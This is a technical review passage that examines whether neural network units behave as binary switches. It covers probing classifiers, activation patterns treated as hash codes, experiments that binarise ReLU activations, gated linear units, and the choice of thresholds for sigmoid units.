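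Davel and colleagues applied the three versions to each layer of trained networks, on training and test images, and found that the units of a single layer can predict the class accurately. The on/off states and the pre-activations could classify images alone or in combination. The success of the discrete version in late layers fits the perplexity results. When a unit is on for almost all images of some classes and almost none of the others, its state rules out many classes at once, and different units rule out different classes.

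Davel and colleagues interpret these results as the product of two cooperating systems. The discrete system gives each unit its own group of training images, and the continuous system tunes the unit's weights to features that matter within that group. On this view, a network generalises well when its many classifiers, trained on different subsets of the data, agree. They also applied the three versions to a sigmoid network.

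### What the accuracy of a layer classifier means

The pre-activation used by the continuous system also determines the on/off state used by the discrete one. For example, a unit with z = 1.2 is on. For a single unit with perfectly estimated probabilities, the continuous system therefore can't do worse than the discrete one. If the discrete system does better in some layer, the cause must be how the classifiers estimate the curves or combine the units. If both do well, much of the continuous system's success may come from the sign. Measuring what the magnitude adds would require comparing images for which the unit is in the same state.

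The continuous version also uses information that the network discards. A ReLU unit outputs 0 at both z = −0.1 and z = −3, so the next layer receives the same input in both cases, but the fitted curves can have different values at these two points. The combined version is closest to what the next layer receives, which is the value of z when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

Multiplying the units' estimates is also a problem, because it is correct only if the units are independent within each class. Suppose five units are exact copies, each of which makes class A three times as likely as class B. Together they provide no more evidence than one of them, yet multiplying their estimates gives odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in favour of A. If a sixth unit correctly favours B by 100 to 1, the classifier still picks A. With only one copy, the odds would favour B by about 33 to 1.

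Trained units are rarely exact copies, but units that respond to the same features tend to deviate together. The resulting errors make the product far too confident, though they needn't change which class scores highest when most units favour the same one. The classifier's accuracy is best read as a minimum for how well the on/off states separate the classes, since a method that accounted for the dependence between units would do at least as well, given enough data.

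In an early layer, this minimum can be far below what the bits contain. In Mouton and Davel's MNIST networks with 100 units per layer, no two classes shared a pattern even in the first layer. A table listing every pattern with its class would therefore classify all 55,000 training images correctly from the first layer's on/off states, but it would be useless for most new images. The relation between bits and classes is much simpler in the late layers, so a rule learned from some images can work on others.

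The layer classifiers are also fitted with the correct labels, and nothing in the network works the way they do. They are probes, classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information can be read from them. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property from a network's internal representations after a probe had read it. This didn't always greatly reduce the network's performance on its original task.

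*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, notes that a probe may also miss information that is there because the probe is too simple to extract it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches of both kinds in vision transformers, a type of image network, that had learned to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count.

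Some probes do detect features that a network relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and compared the ones that mattered to a probe with the ones the model's output was sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

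The networks that Davel and colleagues studied have no connections that skip a layer, so they must use information from every layer. The layer classifiers can't show whether the networks use the on/off states, the magnitudes or both. Göring and colleagues address that question with sign flips.

### Patterns as hash codes

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, also tested whether activation patterns separate the classes, but they used the whole network's pattern instead of one layer's and included convolutional networks. They call this pattern the neural code and compare it to a hash code, a string of bits that serves as a compact label for a piece of data. A useful code of this kind should differ from one image to the next but be similar for similar images.

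For the first property, He and colleagues define a redundancy ratio of (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m is the number of different codes they have. Ten images with eight different codes have a ratio of 0.2, and the ratio is 0 if every image has its own code. They found ratios of almost zero for trained networks of several architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

To test the second property, they applied standard algorithms to the bits. K-nearest neighbours (K-NN) gives an image the most common class among the images with the closest codes. K-Means sorts the codes into ten clusters without using the labels, which are used only afterwards to name the clusters. These were the accuracies for five convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

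| Network | K-NN accuracy (%) | K-Means accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.49 | 99.66 |
| VGG-18 | 99.33 | 99.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32 | 98.96 |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24 | 98.31 |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59 | 69.87 |

The K-Means results are more remarkable because the clusters form without labels. In four of the five networks, the codes fell into ten groups that matched the digits almost perfectly. In the fifth, DenseNet-28, codes had close neighbours of the same digit, but the ten clusters did not match the ten digits well. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are residual networks, so the codes of residual networks can separate digits too.

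These results concern the bits of the whole network. The low redundancy ratio is less impressive than it may seem, because two images with different patterns in the first layer have different full codes whatever the later layers do. He and colleagues found that even an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own code, because random weights cut the input space finely enough. K-NN and the other algorithms performed poorly on those codes, since codes of the same class become similar only through training.

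The codes also need enough units to separate the classes. He and colleagues varied the width of a single hidden layer from 3 to 100 units on MNIST. Three units allow only eight patterns, fewer than the ten digits. In the narrowest layers, the redundancy ratio was close to 1 and accuracy was about 25%. As the layer widened, accuracy rose above 90% for K-NN and for logistic regression, a linear classifier they also applied to the bits, but only to about 70% for K-Means.

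CIFAR-10 was harder. K-NN and logistic regression classified about 50% of the test images correctly from the on/off codes of fully connected networks with five hidden layers, at the larger widths. The networks themselves did about as well on the raw images, so the codes preserved most of the networks' accuracy.

Longer training and more training images also improved the codes. Wrong labels on 10% to 30% of the MNIST training images made them only somewhat worse. The type of input mattered most. When He and colleagues fed random points to networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio rose above 0.8, so most points shared a code with others. They suggest that training shrinks the linear regions where the data lie and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged. They also tried to train networks on images of pure noise, but accuracy stayed at 11%, so they had no codes from a well-trained network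 to examine.

One of their experiments comes close to repeating the work of Davel and colleagues. In networks with five layers of 40 units trained on CIFAR-10, they classified images from each layer's code separately. In the first layer, almost every image had its own code, but classification was relatively poor. In later layers, more images shared codes and accuracy improved. Classification from the last layer's 40 bits was about as accurate as from all 200 bits of the network. The two groups used different image sets and classifiers but found the same progression in fully connected ReLU networks.

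The on/off states of units in later layers depend on the magnitudes of earlier outputs as well as on which earlier units are on. For example, the ReLU unit whose pre-activation is near 5 for trousers and near 1 for coats is on for both, so its state doesn't separate them. A unit in the next layer that receives this output with a weight of 1 and a bias of −3 has a pre-activation near 2 for trousers and near −2 for coats, so it is on only for trousers. Late layers may therefore separate the classes by their on/off states because earlier layers passed on magnitudes, and those late states can't show whether the network could have separated the classes without the magnitudes.

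## Can a ReLU network do without its magnitudes?

Experimenters can test how much a trained network relies on its magnitudes by removing them from a layer and seeing what still works. The result depends on how many layers they change, where they set the threshold, and whether they retrain anything afterwards.

### One layer at a time

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 with five convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. It was already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers changed every positive output of a layer to 1 and left the zeros alone. Without retraining the network, they then trained a linear classifier on these binary outputs to recognise 20 kinds of object in another set of photographs.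 The scores are mean average precision, which is 100% if, for each kind of object, the classifier ranks every image that contains it above every image that doesn't.

| Layer | Score with magnitudes (%) | Score with bits only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Convolutional 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Convolutional 3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| Convolutional 4 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 65.6 | 60.8 |
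| Fully connected 1 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues' description of the loss as negligible fits the fully connected layers, where the loss is no larger than the spread they report, but not the first convolutional layer, which lost almost a third of its score. This is probably because 87.5% of that layer's outputs were positive, so most of its bits were 1 and gave the classifier little information. In the fifth layer, only about 28% were positive.

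They also tested the fifth layer on object detection, where the system has to locate each object as well as name it. Removing the magnitudes lowered the score from 47.6% to 45.7%. Keeping the magnitudes but discarding where filters responded lowered it to 25.4%. For this task, where a filter was on mattered much more than how strongly it responded.

In these tests, a new classifier took over from the rest of the network. Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, kept the later layers instead. They were developing a training method that assumes most of the class information in a unit fits into one binary variable, and they wanted to check this assumption. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they replaced the ReLU function of one layer with a two-valued step:

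output = m if z ≥ m, and 0 if z < m

Here m is the mean of the positive pre-activations. They then fine-tuned the layers above the altered one, meaning that they trained those layers further. These were the test accuracies:

| Network | Original (%) | Late layer altered (%) | Middle layer altered (%) | First layer altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers | 64.68 | 64.92 | 62.45 | 61.13 |
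| Similar to AlexNet | 83.25 | 82.71 | 82.38 | 82.01 |
| Inception (convolutional) | 91.34 | 91.41 | 90.88 | 90.21 |
| ResNet (residual) | 93.24 | 92.67 | 92.09 | 91.99 |

The largest loss was 3.55 percentage points in the fully connected network and 1.25 points in the others. Differences of a few tenths may be noise, since the paper elsewhere reports 92.95% for a ResNet trained without regularisation. Even altering the first layer caused only a small loss.

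The bit kept in this experiment differs from the ReLU gate's bit. The unit described earlier has a pre-activation near 5 for trousers and near 1 for coats. If the two garments are equally common, m is about 3, so the step outputs 3 for trousers and 0 for coats, while the ReLU gate is on for both. The SHADE experiment therefore shows that one well-placed bit per unit can replace the magnitude, which is a weaker claim than that the ReLU's own on/off state can. When the first layer was altered, fine-tuning also let almost the whole network adapt to the change, so the result doesn't establish that the original network relied only on bits.

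In work carried out in 2020, Jung, Choi and colleagues (*On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, 2024) replaced the outputs of one layer at a time with the ReLU on/off states, without retraining the network. They multiplied the states by a constant to keep the layer at roughly its old scale, so outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 6 might become 0, 3, 3 and 3.

They published the accuracies as curves, without exact figures. In a network with five convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, altering the last of these layers kept accuracy close to the original, but altering an intermediate one lowered it. Accuracy tended to be lower in layers where more units were on. The same design trained on MNIST did well with bits in either the first or the last layer. In VGG16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, using bits in the last layer also preserved much of the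 accuracy, while the results for earlier layers fluctuated.

Without retraining, these accuracies are only a lower limit on how much information the bits contain. The limit may be loose because the scale of a ReLU unit is partly arbitrary. Suppose two units output 20 and 2 when they are on, and their outgoing weights are 0.1 and 1, so that each contributes 2 to the next layer. Replacing both outputs with their average, 11, changes the contributions to 1.1 and 11. But if the first unit were rescaled beforehand to output 2 through a weight of 1, the network would compute the same function, and replacing both outputs with their average would do no harm. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from mismatched scales rather than from losing information in the magnitudes.

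Jung and colleagues also tried replacing each unit's output with its path count, the number of active paths that reach it from the input. If magnitudes mostly reflected path counts, the counts should work better than bits. They did on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or in VGG16. In the CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between path counts and pre-activations was between −0.01 and 0.03 in every layer. How strongly a unit responds thus depends on the weights and the image, and counting active paths can't recover it.

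They also tested heat maps that mark the parts of an image that support a given class. They arranged four photographs in a grid and checked whether the map pointed to the right one. For GoogLeNet, a version of Inception, maps made from the last convolutional layer's on/off states were right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% for maps made from its magnitudes. The on/off states also did better in two other networks, but by less. The magnitudes did better in a second test, which removed pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured the effect on accuracy.

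### Every layer at once

A network might still work when any one layer outputs only bits because its other layers keep their magnitudes. In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) removed the magnitudes from every layer of ordinary trained ReLU networks as a baseline for their own method.

| Data set | Original (%) | Last hidden layer binary (%) | Last hidden layer binary, classifier retrained (%) | All layers binary (%) |
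|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.11 | 95.38 | 98.37 | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.40 | 38.04 | 62.39 | 18.15 |
| ImageNet | 56.66 | 53.67 | 54.06 | 0.1 |

With binary activations in every layer, the ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 55.10% to 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 network did only slightly better than chance.

Scale may explain part of this collapse, since Wu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the bits. Errors also build up, because a change in one layer's outputs can turn units in the next layer on or off. For a fairer test, Wu and colleagues made the layers binary one at a time from the front, retraining all the later layers at each step. This raised accuracy to 45.48% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 27.73% of the images, compared with 0.5% without retraining and 78.35% for the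 original network. Retraining can correct the scale of the later layers' inputs, so the remaining gap of 30 points on CIFAR-10 probably comes from information that the early layers lost.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 13 points when Wu and colleagues binarised only the last hidden layer, even after they retrained the classifier. The comparable loss in the SHADE experiment was at most about half a point. The higher threshold in that experiment may have helped, but the networks were different and Blot and colleagues could retrain everything above the altered layer.

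### Separate weights for gates and values

In an ordinary ReLU unit, the same weights determine whether the unit is on and how large its output is. To find out how much each of these roles contributes, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave each role its own weights:

g(x) = T(u · x) × (w · x)

Here u · x is the weighted sum of the inputs with weights u, and T is the usual gate. They call this unit a gated linear unit (GaLU). If u = w, it is a ReLU unit without a bias. If u and w differ, the unit can be on and still have a negative output. For example, with input x = (3, 1), u = (1, −1) and w = (0, −2), u · x = 2, so the unit is on and outputs w · x = −2.

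Gradient descent can't train the gate weights u, because the gate's slope is zero. Fiat and colleagues therefore set u at random, left it fixed and trained only the value weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, training is then a form of linear regression. Each unit either copies the whole input or replaces it with zeros, and the output is a weighted sum of all the resulting entries.

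A GaLU network is easier to analyse than a ReLU network, and in several tests it performed almost as well. To memorise m random points with d inputs each, both kinds of network needed about m/d units. For 10,000 points with 100 inputs, that is 100 units, which have 10,000 value weights in total. When there were too few units to memorise every point, a GaLU network needed about twice as many as a ReLU network to do equally well. ReLU was slightly better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and visibly better on data that a linear classifier could separate. Both failed completely at deciding whether a list of 100 entries, each 1 or −1, contained an even number of −1s.

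A shallow network can thus learn a good deal even when its gates are not trained. Fiat and colleagues do not claim that the two models are equivalent, and they note that in some problems sharing the weights steers ReLU training in a better direction. Their analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Keeping the gates and relearning the values

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated gates from values in deep networks and reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that almost all the useful information is in the gates. They split each path's contribution to the sum over paths described earlier into two factors. A path's entry in the neural path feature is the input at the start of the path times the product of the gates along it. Its entry in the neural path value is the product of the weights along it. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the network's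 output.

For the small network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the entries are as follows.

| Path | Feature at (3, 1) | Feature at (1, 3) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ through the first unit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ through the first unit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x₁ through the second unit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ through the second unit | 0 | 3 | 1 |

At (1, 3), for example, the output is 1 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 2. Only the features change with the input. Training an ordinary ReLU network changes both the features and the values, since both depend on the weights.

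To train the gates and the values separately, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks of the same shape, both of which receive the image. The feature network determines which units are on. The value network computes pre-activations with its own weights but uses the feature network's gates instead of its own, so each pre-activation passes only if the corresponding unit in the feature network is on.

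In the main experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a frozen copy of a trained ReLU network as the feature network and trained the value network from random weights. For comparison, they did the same with a frozen feature network whose weights were random. They used a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one of which averages each filter's outputs over the whole image before classifying it. They trained each with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives mean test accuracies over five runs, and its last column gives the share of the gap between random gates and an ordinary ReLU network that the learned gates closed.

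| Network and training method | Random gates (%) | Learned gates (%) | Ordinary ReLU (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, averaging, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
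| CIFAR-10, averaging, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

The claim that almost all the information is in the gates fits the last two rows well, but in the third row the learned gates closed only half of the gap. The first column also helps explain why Fiat and colleagues found so little benefit from learning the gates. On MNIST, random gates are already within about two points of an ordinary network, which leaves little to gain. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-10.

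The gates keep improving during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh took gates from the averaging network after every ten epochs and trained a new value network with each set. Accuracy rose from 72% with the gates from epoch 10 to 79.43% with those from epoch 60. But learned gates aren't essential even here, since a method that imitates an infinitely wide convolutional network, whose gates are not learned, reached 77.43%.

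This experiment is about where a network stores what it has learned, not whether it can do without magnitudes. The value network passes real numbers from layer to layer, as an ordinary ReLU network does. The neural path feature contains the input's pixel values, so it isn't purely binary either. To find the gates for a new image, the frozen feature network has to run as usual, magnitudes included. The experiment does show that, given good gates, gradient descent can find new weights that work about as well as the old ones, though it needs the labelled training images to do so.

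Later work also fixes the gates to study how ReLU networks learn. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) freezes them either at the start or after some ordinary training. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) compares a ReLU network of 128 hidden units with two networks whose gates are fixed from the start. One network's gates suit a linear task, and the other's suit exclusive-or, where the answer is positive if exactly one of two inputs is positive. Throughout training, the ReLU network's loss followed that of whichever gated network learned faster. In this small task, the choice of gates accounts for the whole course of learning, but the weights behind the gates still have to be learned as real numbers.

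### Networks trained to use two-valued units

The method that Wu and colleagues proposed makes units binary during training. Their activation function is

f(z) = min(max(kz + 0.5, 0), 1)

which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides. The slope k is trainable, and an extra term in the loss, −log|k|, rewards steeper slopes. With k = 1, a pre-activation of 0.3 gives an output of 0.8. With k = 10, the output is 1. As k grows, the function approaches a step, and after training Wu and colleagues replaced it with a true step. Imposing binary outputs on every layer from the start, they write, would make training unreasonably difficult.

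With all layers binary, the CIFAR-10 network reached 72.14% accuracy, or 73.08% after its final classifier was retrained. The ordinary ReLU network reached 75.40%, but only 18.15% when binarised directly. On ImageNet, the binary network reached 43.33% and the ordinary one 55.10%. Doubling the number of filters and units raised the binary network's accuracy to 76.22% on CIFAR-10 and 49.85% on ImageNet. The larger CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate than the smaller ReLU network, though it had reached 78.05% earlier in training, when many of its outputs were not yet binary.

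They also restricted most of the weights to −1 and 1. CIFAR-10 accuracy then fell to 63.55%, and the network had to be four times as wide to get back to 75.07%. Binarized neural networks, introduced in 2016, likewise use two values for both weights and activations when they process an image. The step function that produces these values has a slope of zero, so training uses a nonzero slope in its place.

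Two-valued units can therefore support good image classification, but these networks had to be trained to use them. Wu and colleagues stress that their method learns a different representation and does not merely threshold ReLU outputs. In their ImageNet network, 42% of the outputs in the last hidden layer were 1, whereas in an ordinary AlexNet most units in that layer are off for any given image.

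## Where should the threshold of a sigmoid unit be set?

A ReLU unit's formula sets its threshold at z = 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. A sigmoid curve has no such jump, so classifying a sigmoid unit as on or off requires choosing a cutoff for its output. Pretorius counts the unit as on if its activation is above 0.5 and off otherwise, but acknowledges that a sigmoid unit is never truly inactive. Davel and colleagues use the same rule.

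### The case for 0.5

One reason they give for a threshold of 0.5 is that it divides the sigmoid's range in half. The sigmoid is also steepest there, and they expect training to push activations away from that point, towards 0 or 1.

A threshold of 0.5 splits the output range in half, but it doesn't necessarily split the images in half. A unit that outputs between 0.6 and 0.9 is on for every image, and one that outputs between 0.1 and 0.4 is off for every image. The second unit counts as dead under this rule, even if its output varies with the class and later layers use that variation. Pretorius counted 10.5% of the units in an eight-layer sigmoid network trained on MNIST as dead by this rule. A dead ReLU unit, by contrast, outputs exactly 0 for every image, so it contributes nothing to later layers.

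The argument from the slope is that a unit with an output near 0.5 can change quickly, while a saturated unit changes slowly. Over many training steps, outputs might therefore collect near 0 and 1, as they did in the MNIST networks on which Pretorius based the expectation. But the error, not the slope, determines the direction of each change. If an output of 0.6 gives the lowest loss for some image, gradient descent will tend to move the output towards 0.6 from above or below.

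Some sigmoid units still produce intermediate outputs after training. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information in memory cells. Some of its sigmoid units act as soft gates, whose outputs between 0 and 1 multiply what the network writes to a cell, keeps in it or reads from it. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) examined these gates in an LSTM trained to translate German into English. Their outputs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a training method designed to make them binary did bring them close to 0 and 1. Units that multiply other signals may behave differently from ordinary hidden units, but the sigmoid's steepness in the middle evidently isn't enough to drive outputs toward 0 or 1.

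There is a better argument for 0.5, which doesn't depend on what training does. The sigmoid always rises with z, so a threshold on the output is also a threshold on the pre-activation. For any threshold t between 0 and 1,

σ(z) > t exactly when z > ln(t/(1 − t))

| Threshold on the output | Threshold on z |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

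With t = 0.5, the boundary between on and off is the set of inputs where z = 0. This is a line if the unit has two inputs, a plane if it has three and a hyperplane if it has more. A ReLU unit with the same weights and bias has the same boundary.

The boundary at z = 0 also stays in place if we multiply the unit's weights and bias by a positive factor, but any other boundary moves. For example, a factor of 10 moves the boundary for a threshold of 0.9 from 2.20 to 0.22 on the original z scale. As the factor grows, the boundaries for all thresholds approach z = 0, and the sigmoid approaches a step function. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) uses this step function in a theoretical model, the saturated LSTM. The model's gates are 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the 0.5 rule is exact for them.

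Göring and colleagues propose the same boundary for softplus, log(1 + e^z), whose output is also always positive. They would use the sign of z rather than the sign of the output, but they haven't tested this.

The match with ReLU holds only for units that receive the same inputs. Suppose a first-layer unit with z = 2 feeds a second-layer unit that has a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. If both are ReLU units, the second has z = 2 − 1 = 1 and is on. If both are sigmoid units, the first outputs 0.88, so the second has z = 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 and is off. Copying the weights of a deep ReLU network into a sigmoid network therefore preserves the on/off states in the first layer but not necessarily in later ones.

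### How much the bit leaves out

Suppose we replace a sigmoid unit's output by its bit, 1 for on and 0 for off. If z is positive, the error is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). If z is negative, the error is σ(z) itself. Both cases fit one formula:

error = σ(−|z|)

| Distance of z from 0 | Output when off | Output when on | Error of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
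| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The error is never more than 0.5. It is close to that maximum near the boundary and shrinks quickly as the unit saturates. A unit at z = −0.1 is off and one at z = 0.1 is on, but their outputs are nearly equal, at 0.475 and 0.525. Through an outgoing weight of 4, they would contribute 1.9 and 2.1 to the next layer.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose 100 units are each 5 from the boundary and feed one unit in the next layer through weights of size 1. In the worst case, their errors of 0.0067 all shift that unit's pre-activation in the same direction, for a total of 0.67. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.07.

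This error measures how far an output is from 0 or 1, not how much information the bit loses. The hypothetical unit that outputs 0.52 for trousers and 0.48 for coats has an error of 0.48 for both garments, yet its bit distinguishes them perfectly. The error disappears if we replace the bit with 0.52 for on and 0.48 for off, instead of 1 and 0. In general, the two values that minimize the mean squared error are the unit's average output when on and its average output when off.

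### The same unit written with tanh

The words "on" and "off" suggest that an off unit is quiet. Whether it is depends partly on how we write the network down, because every sigmoid unit can be rewritten as a tanh unit. Putting z/2 in place of z in the formula tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1 gives tanh(z/2) = 2σ(z) − 1. Therefore

σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2

Now let a layer of sigmoid units with pre-activations z₁, z₂, … feed a unit in the next layer through weights v₁, v₂, … and a bias c. Substituting the formula gives

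Σ vⱼσ(zⱼ) + c = Σ (vⱼ/2) tanh(zⱼ/2) + (c + Σ vⱼ/2)

The right-hand side describes a layer of tanh units. Their incoming weights and biases are half the original ones because each unit receives z/2. Their outgoing weights are also halved, and the next layer's bias increases by half the sum of the original outgoing weights. In a deep network, a weight between two hidden layers is both outgoing and incoming, so it shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

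For example, two sigmoid units with pre-activations −0.1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and −1 feed a unit with bias 0.5. That unit's pre-activation is 2 × 0.475 − 0.953 + 0.5 = 0.497. The corresponding tanh units output −0.050 and 0.905, their outgoing weights are 1 and −0.5, and the next unit's bias becomes 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1. Its pre-activation is still −0.050 − 0.453 + 1 = 0.497.

A sigmoid output above 0.5 corresponds to a positive tanh output, so the on/off state becomes the sign of the tanh unit's output. An off tanh unit can therefore have an output far from zero. At z = −3, the sigmoid unit outputs 0.047, while the tanh unit outputs −0.905, the same magnitude as at z = 3. The tanh units with outputs near zero are those near the on/off boundary. Both networks still compute the same function because the change in the next layer's bias makes up for the difference.

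They don't learn in the same way, however. Gradient descent changes an outgoing weight by −η · a · β, where a is the unit's activation value and β is the error derivative at the next unit, and it changes the next unit's bias by −η · β. Suppose one hidden unit feeds the output, and we train only its outgoing weight and the output's bias, on an image for which z = −3. The activation value a is 0.047 in the sigmoid network and −0.905 in the tanh network. On another image, with z = 3, the output then changes by

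- sigmoid: −ηβ(0.047 × 0.953 + 1) = −1.045ηβ
- tanh: −ηβ(−0.905 × 0.905 + 1) = −0.181ηβ

The two networks gave identical answers before this step, but the step affects the second image nearly six times as much in the sigmoid network. So even though sigmoid and tanh networks can represent the same functions, an experiment on the signs of trained tanh units doesn't show what the bits of trained sigmoid units would look like.

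### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold above 0.5 has the same effect on the bits as keeping it at 0.5 and lowering the unit's bias, by 2.20 for a threshold of 0.9. A high threshold is useful for finding the images or words to which a unit responds strongly, and people who label units by their strongest responses often keep only a small top fraction. There may be no single right value for this purpose. In *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a visual tool for exploring LSTMs, the user selects a stretch of text and sets the threshold by hand. The tool uses the threshold to pick out hidden states, then looks for similar patterns elsewhere in the text. These hidden states can be negative as well as positive, so 0.5 isn't a natural midpoint for them.

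Another option is to give each unit its own threshold, such as the median of its outputs over the training images. Every unit with varied outputs is then on for about half the images. This makes the bit informative for the unit that outputs between 0.6 and 0.9, which is always on under the 0.5 rule. It could also make comparisons with untrained networks fairer. Pretorius found that, in the deeper layers of an untrained sigmoid network, units were on for every image or off for every image. This is probably because the first-layer outputs are all close to 0.5 before training, so the pre-activations in the next layer are close to half the sum of the weights plus the bias, whatever the image. Median thresholds would remove this shared offset and show any remaining differences between images.

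The median is a bad threshold for a unit that picks out one class. Suppose a unit outputs about 0.95 for all 0s, which make up a tenth of the images, and about 0.05 for the other digits, with slight variation. A threshold of 0.5 separates the 0s perfectly. The median is near 0.05, so with that threshold the unit would also be on for 44% of the other images. Median thresholds also depend on the set of images and can turn tiny, meaningless differences into opposite bits. Göring and colleagues mention a median threshold only for activation functions such as z², which give the same output for z and −z. For these functions, they suggest thresholding the absolute value of z.

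We can also use two thresholds and leave units with outputs between them unclassified. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They called a gate left-saturated if its output was below 0.1, right-saturated if it was above 0.9 and unsaturated otherwise, and they measured how often each gate was in each state.

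Some of the gates that control whether a memory cell keeps its value were almost always right-saturated, so their cells could hold information for a long time. Many gates in the second and third layers were close to binary. Gate outputs in the first layer were mostly in the middle band, which Karpathy and colleagues found surprising and struggled to explain. A single threshold at 0.5 would have hidden this difference, because it gives the same bit to outputs of 0.55 and 0.99.

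Two thresholds are therefore useful for testing whether units act like switches. They are less convenient for building activation patterns, because they either give each unit three possible states or require leaving out the undecided units. The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. At an output of 0.1 or 0.9, the sigmoid's slope is 0.09, more than a third of its maximum, so units just beyond those limits are not fully saturated.

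### Clusters instead of thresholds

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to turn trained networks into if-then rules that people could read. Continuous outputs made this difficult, so they reduced hidden units to a few states. Some methods assumed that every hidden unit outputs nearly 0 or nearly 1. Alexander and Mozer, who matched the weights of sigmoid units to the nearest symbolic rule, noted that small weights undermine this assumption because they keep the outputs in the middle, nearly straight part of the curve.

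Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, let the trained network determine how many states each unit needed. Their hidden units used tanh, but by the formula above the method carries over to sigmoid units. It goes through the training examples in order:

1. The unit's activation value for the first example starts a cluster.
2. Each later value joins the nearest cluster if it is within a set tolerance. Otherwise it starts a new one.
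3. The average of each cluster replaces all the values in it.
4. The network runs with these replacement values. If its accuracy falls below the required level, the tolerance is reduced and the clustering starts again.

In one test, they made up 1,000 records of people with attributes such as age and salary, and assigned each person to group A or B by a fixed formula. They trained a network with four hidden units, then removed connections while accuracy stayed above 90%. The remaining network had 17 of the original 386 connections and three hidden units, and it still classified 96.3% of the training records correctly. With a tolerance of 0.6, the first unit needed three values (−1, 0 and 1), the second needed two (0 and 1) and the third needed three (−1, 0.24 and 1).

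A value of 0 becomes 0.5 on the sigmoid's scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would split the clusters centred on 0 in the first two units, giving different bits to values that the method treats as the same. The third unit presents a more basic problem. The table gives the network's output for group A when the first unit's value is −1.

| Second unit | Third unit | Output for group A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
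| 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the second unit is at 0, the answer changes as the third unit goes from 0.24 to 1, and when the second unit is at 1, it changes as the third unit goes from −1 to 0.24. Preserving all six answers therefore requires distinguishing all three of the third unit's values. A single threshold can't do this, because it can separate 0.24 from −1 or from 1, but not from both.

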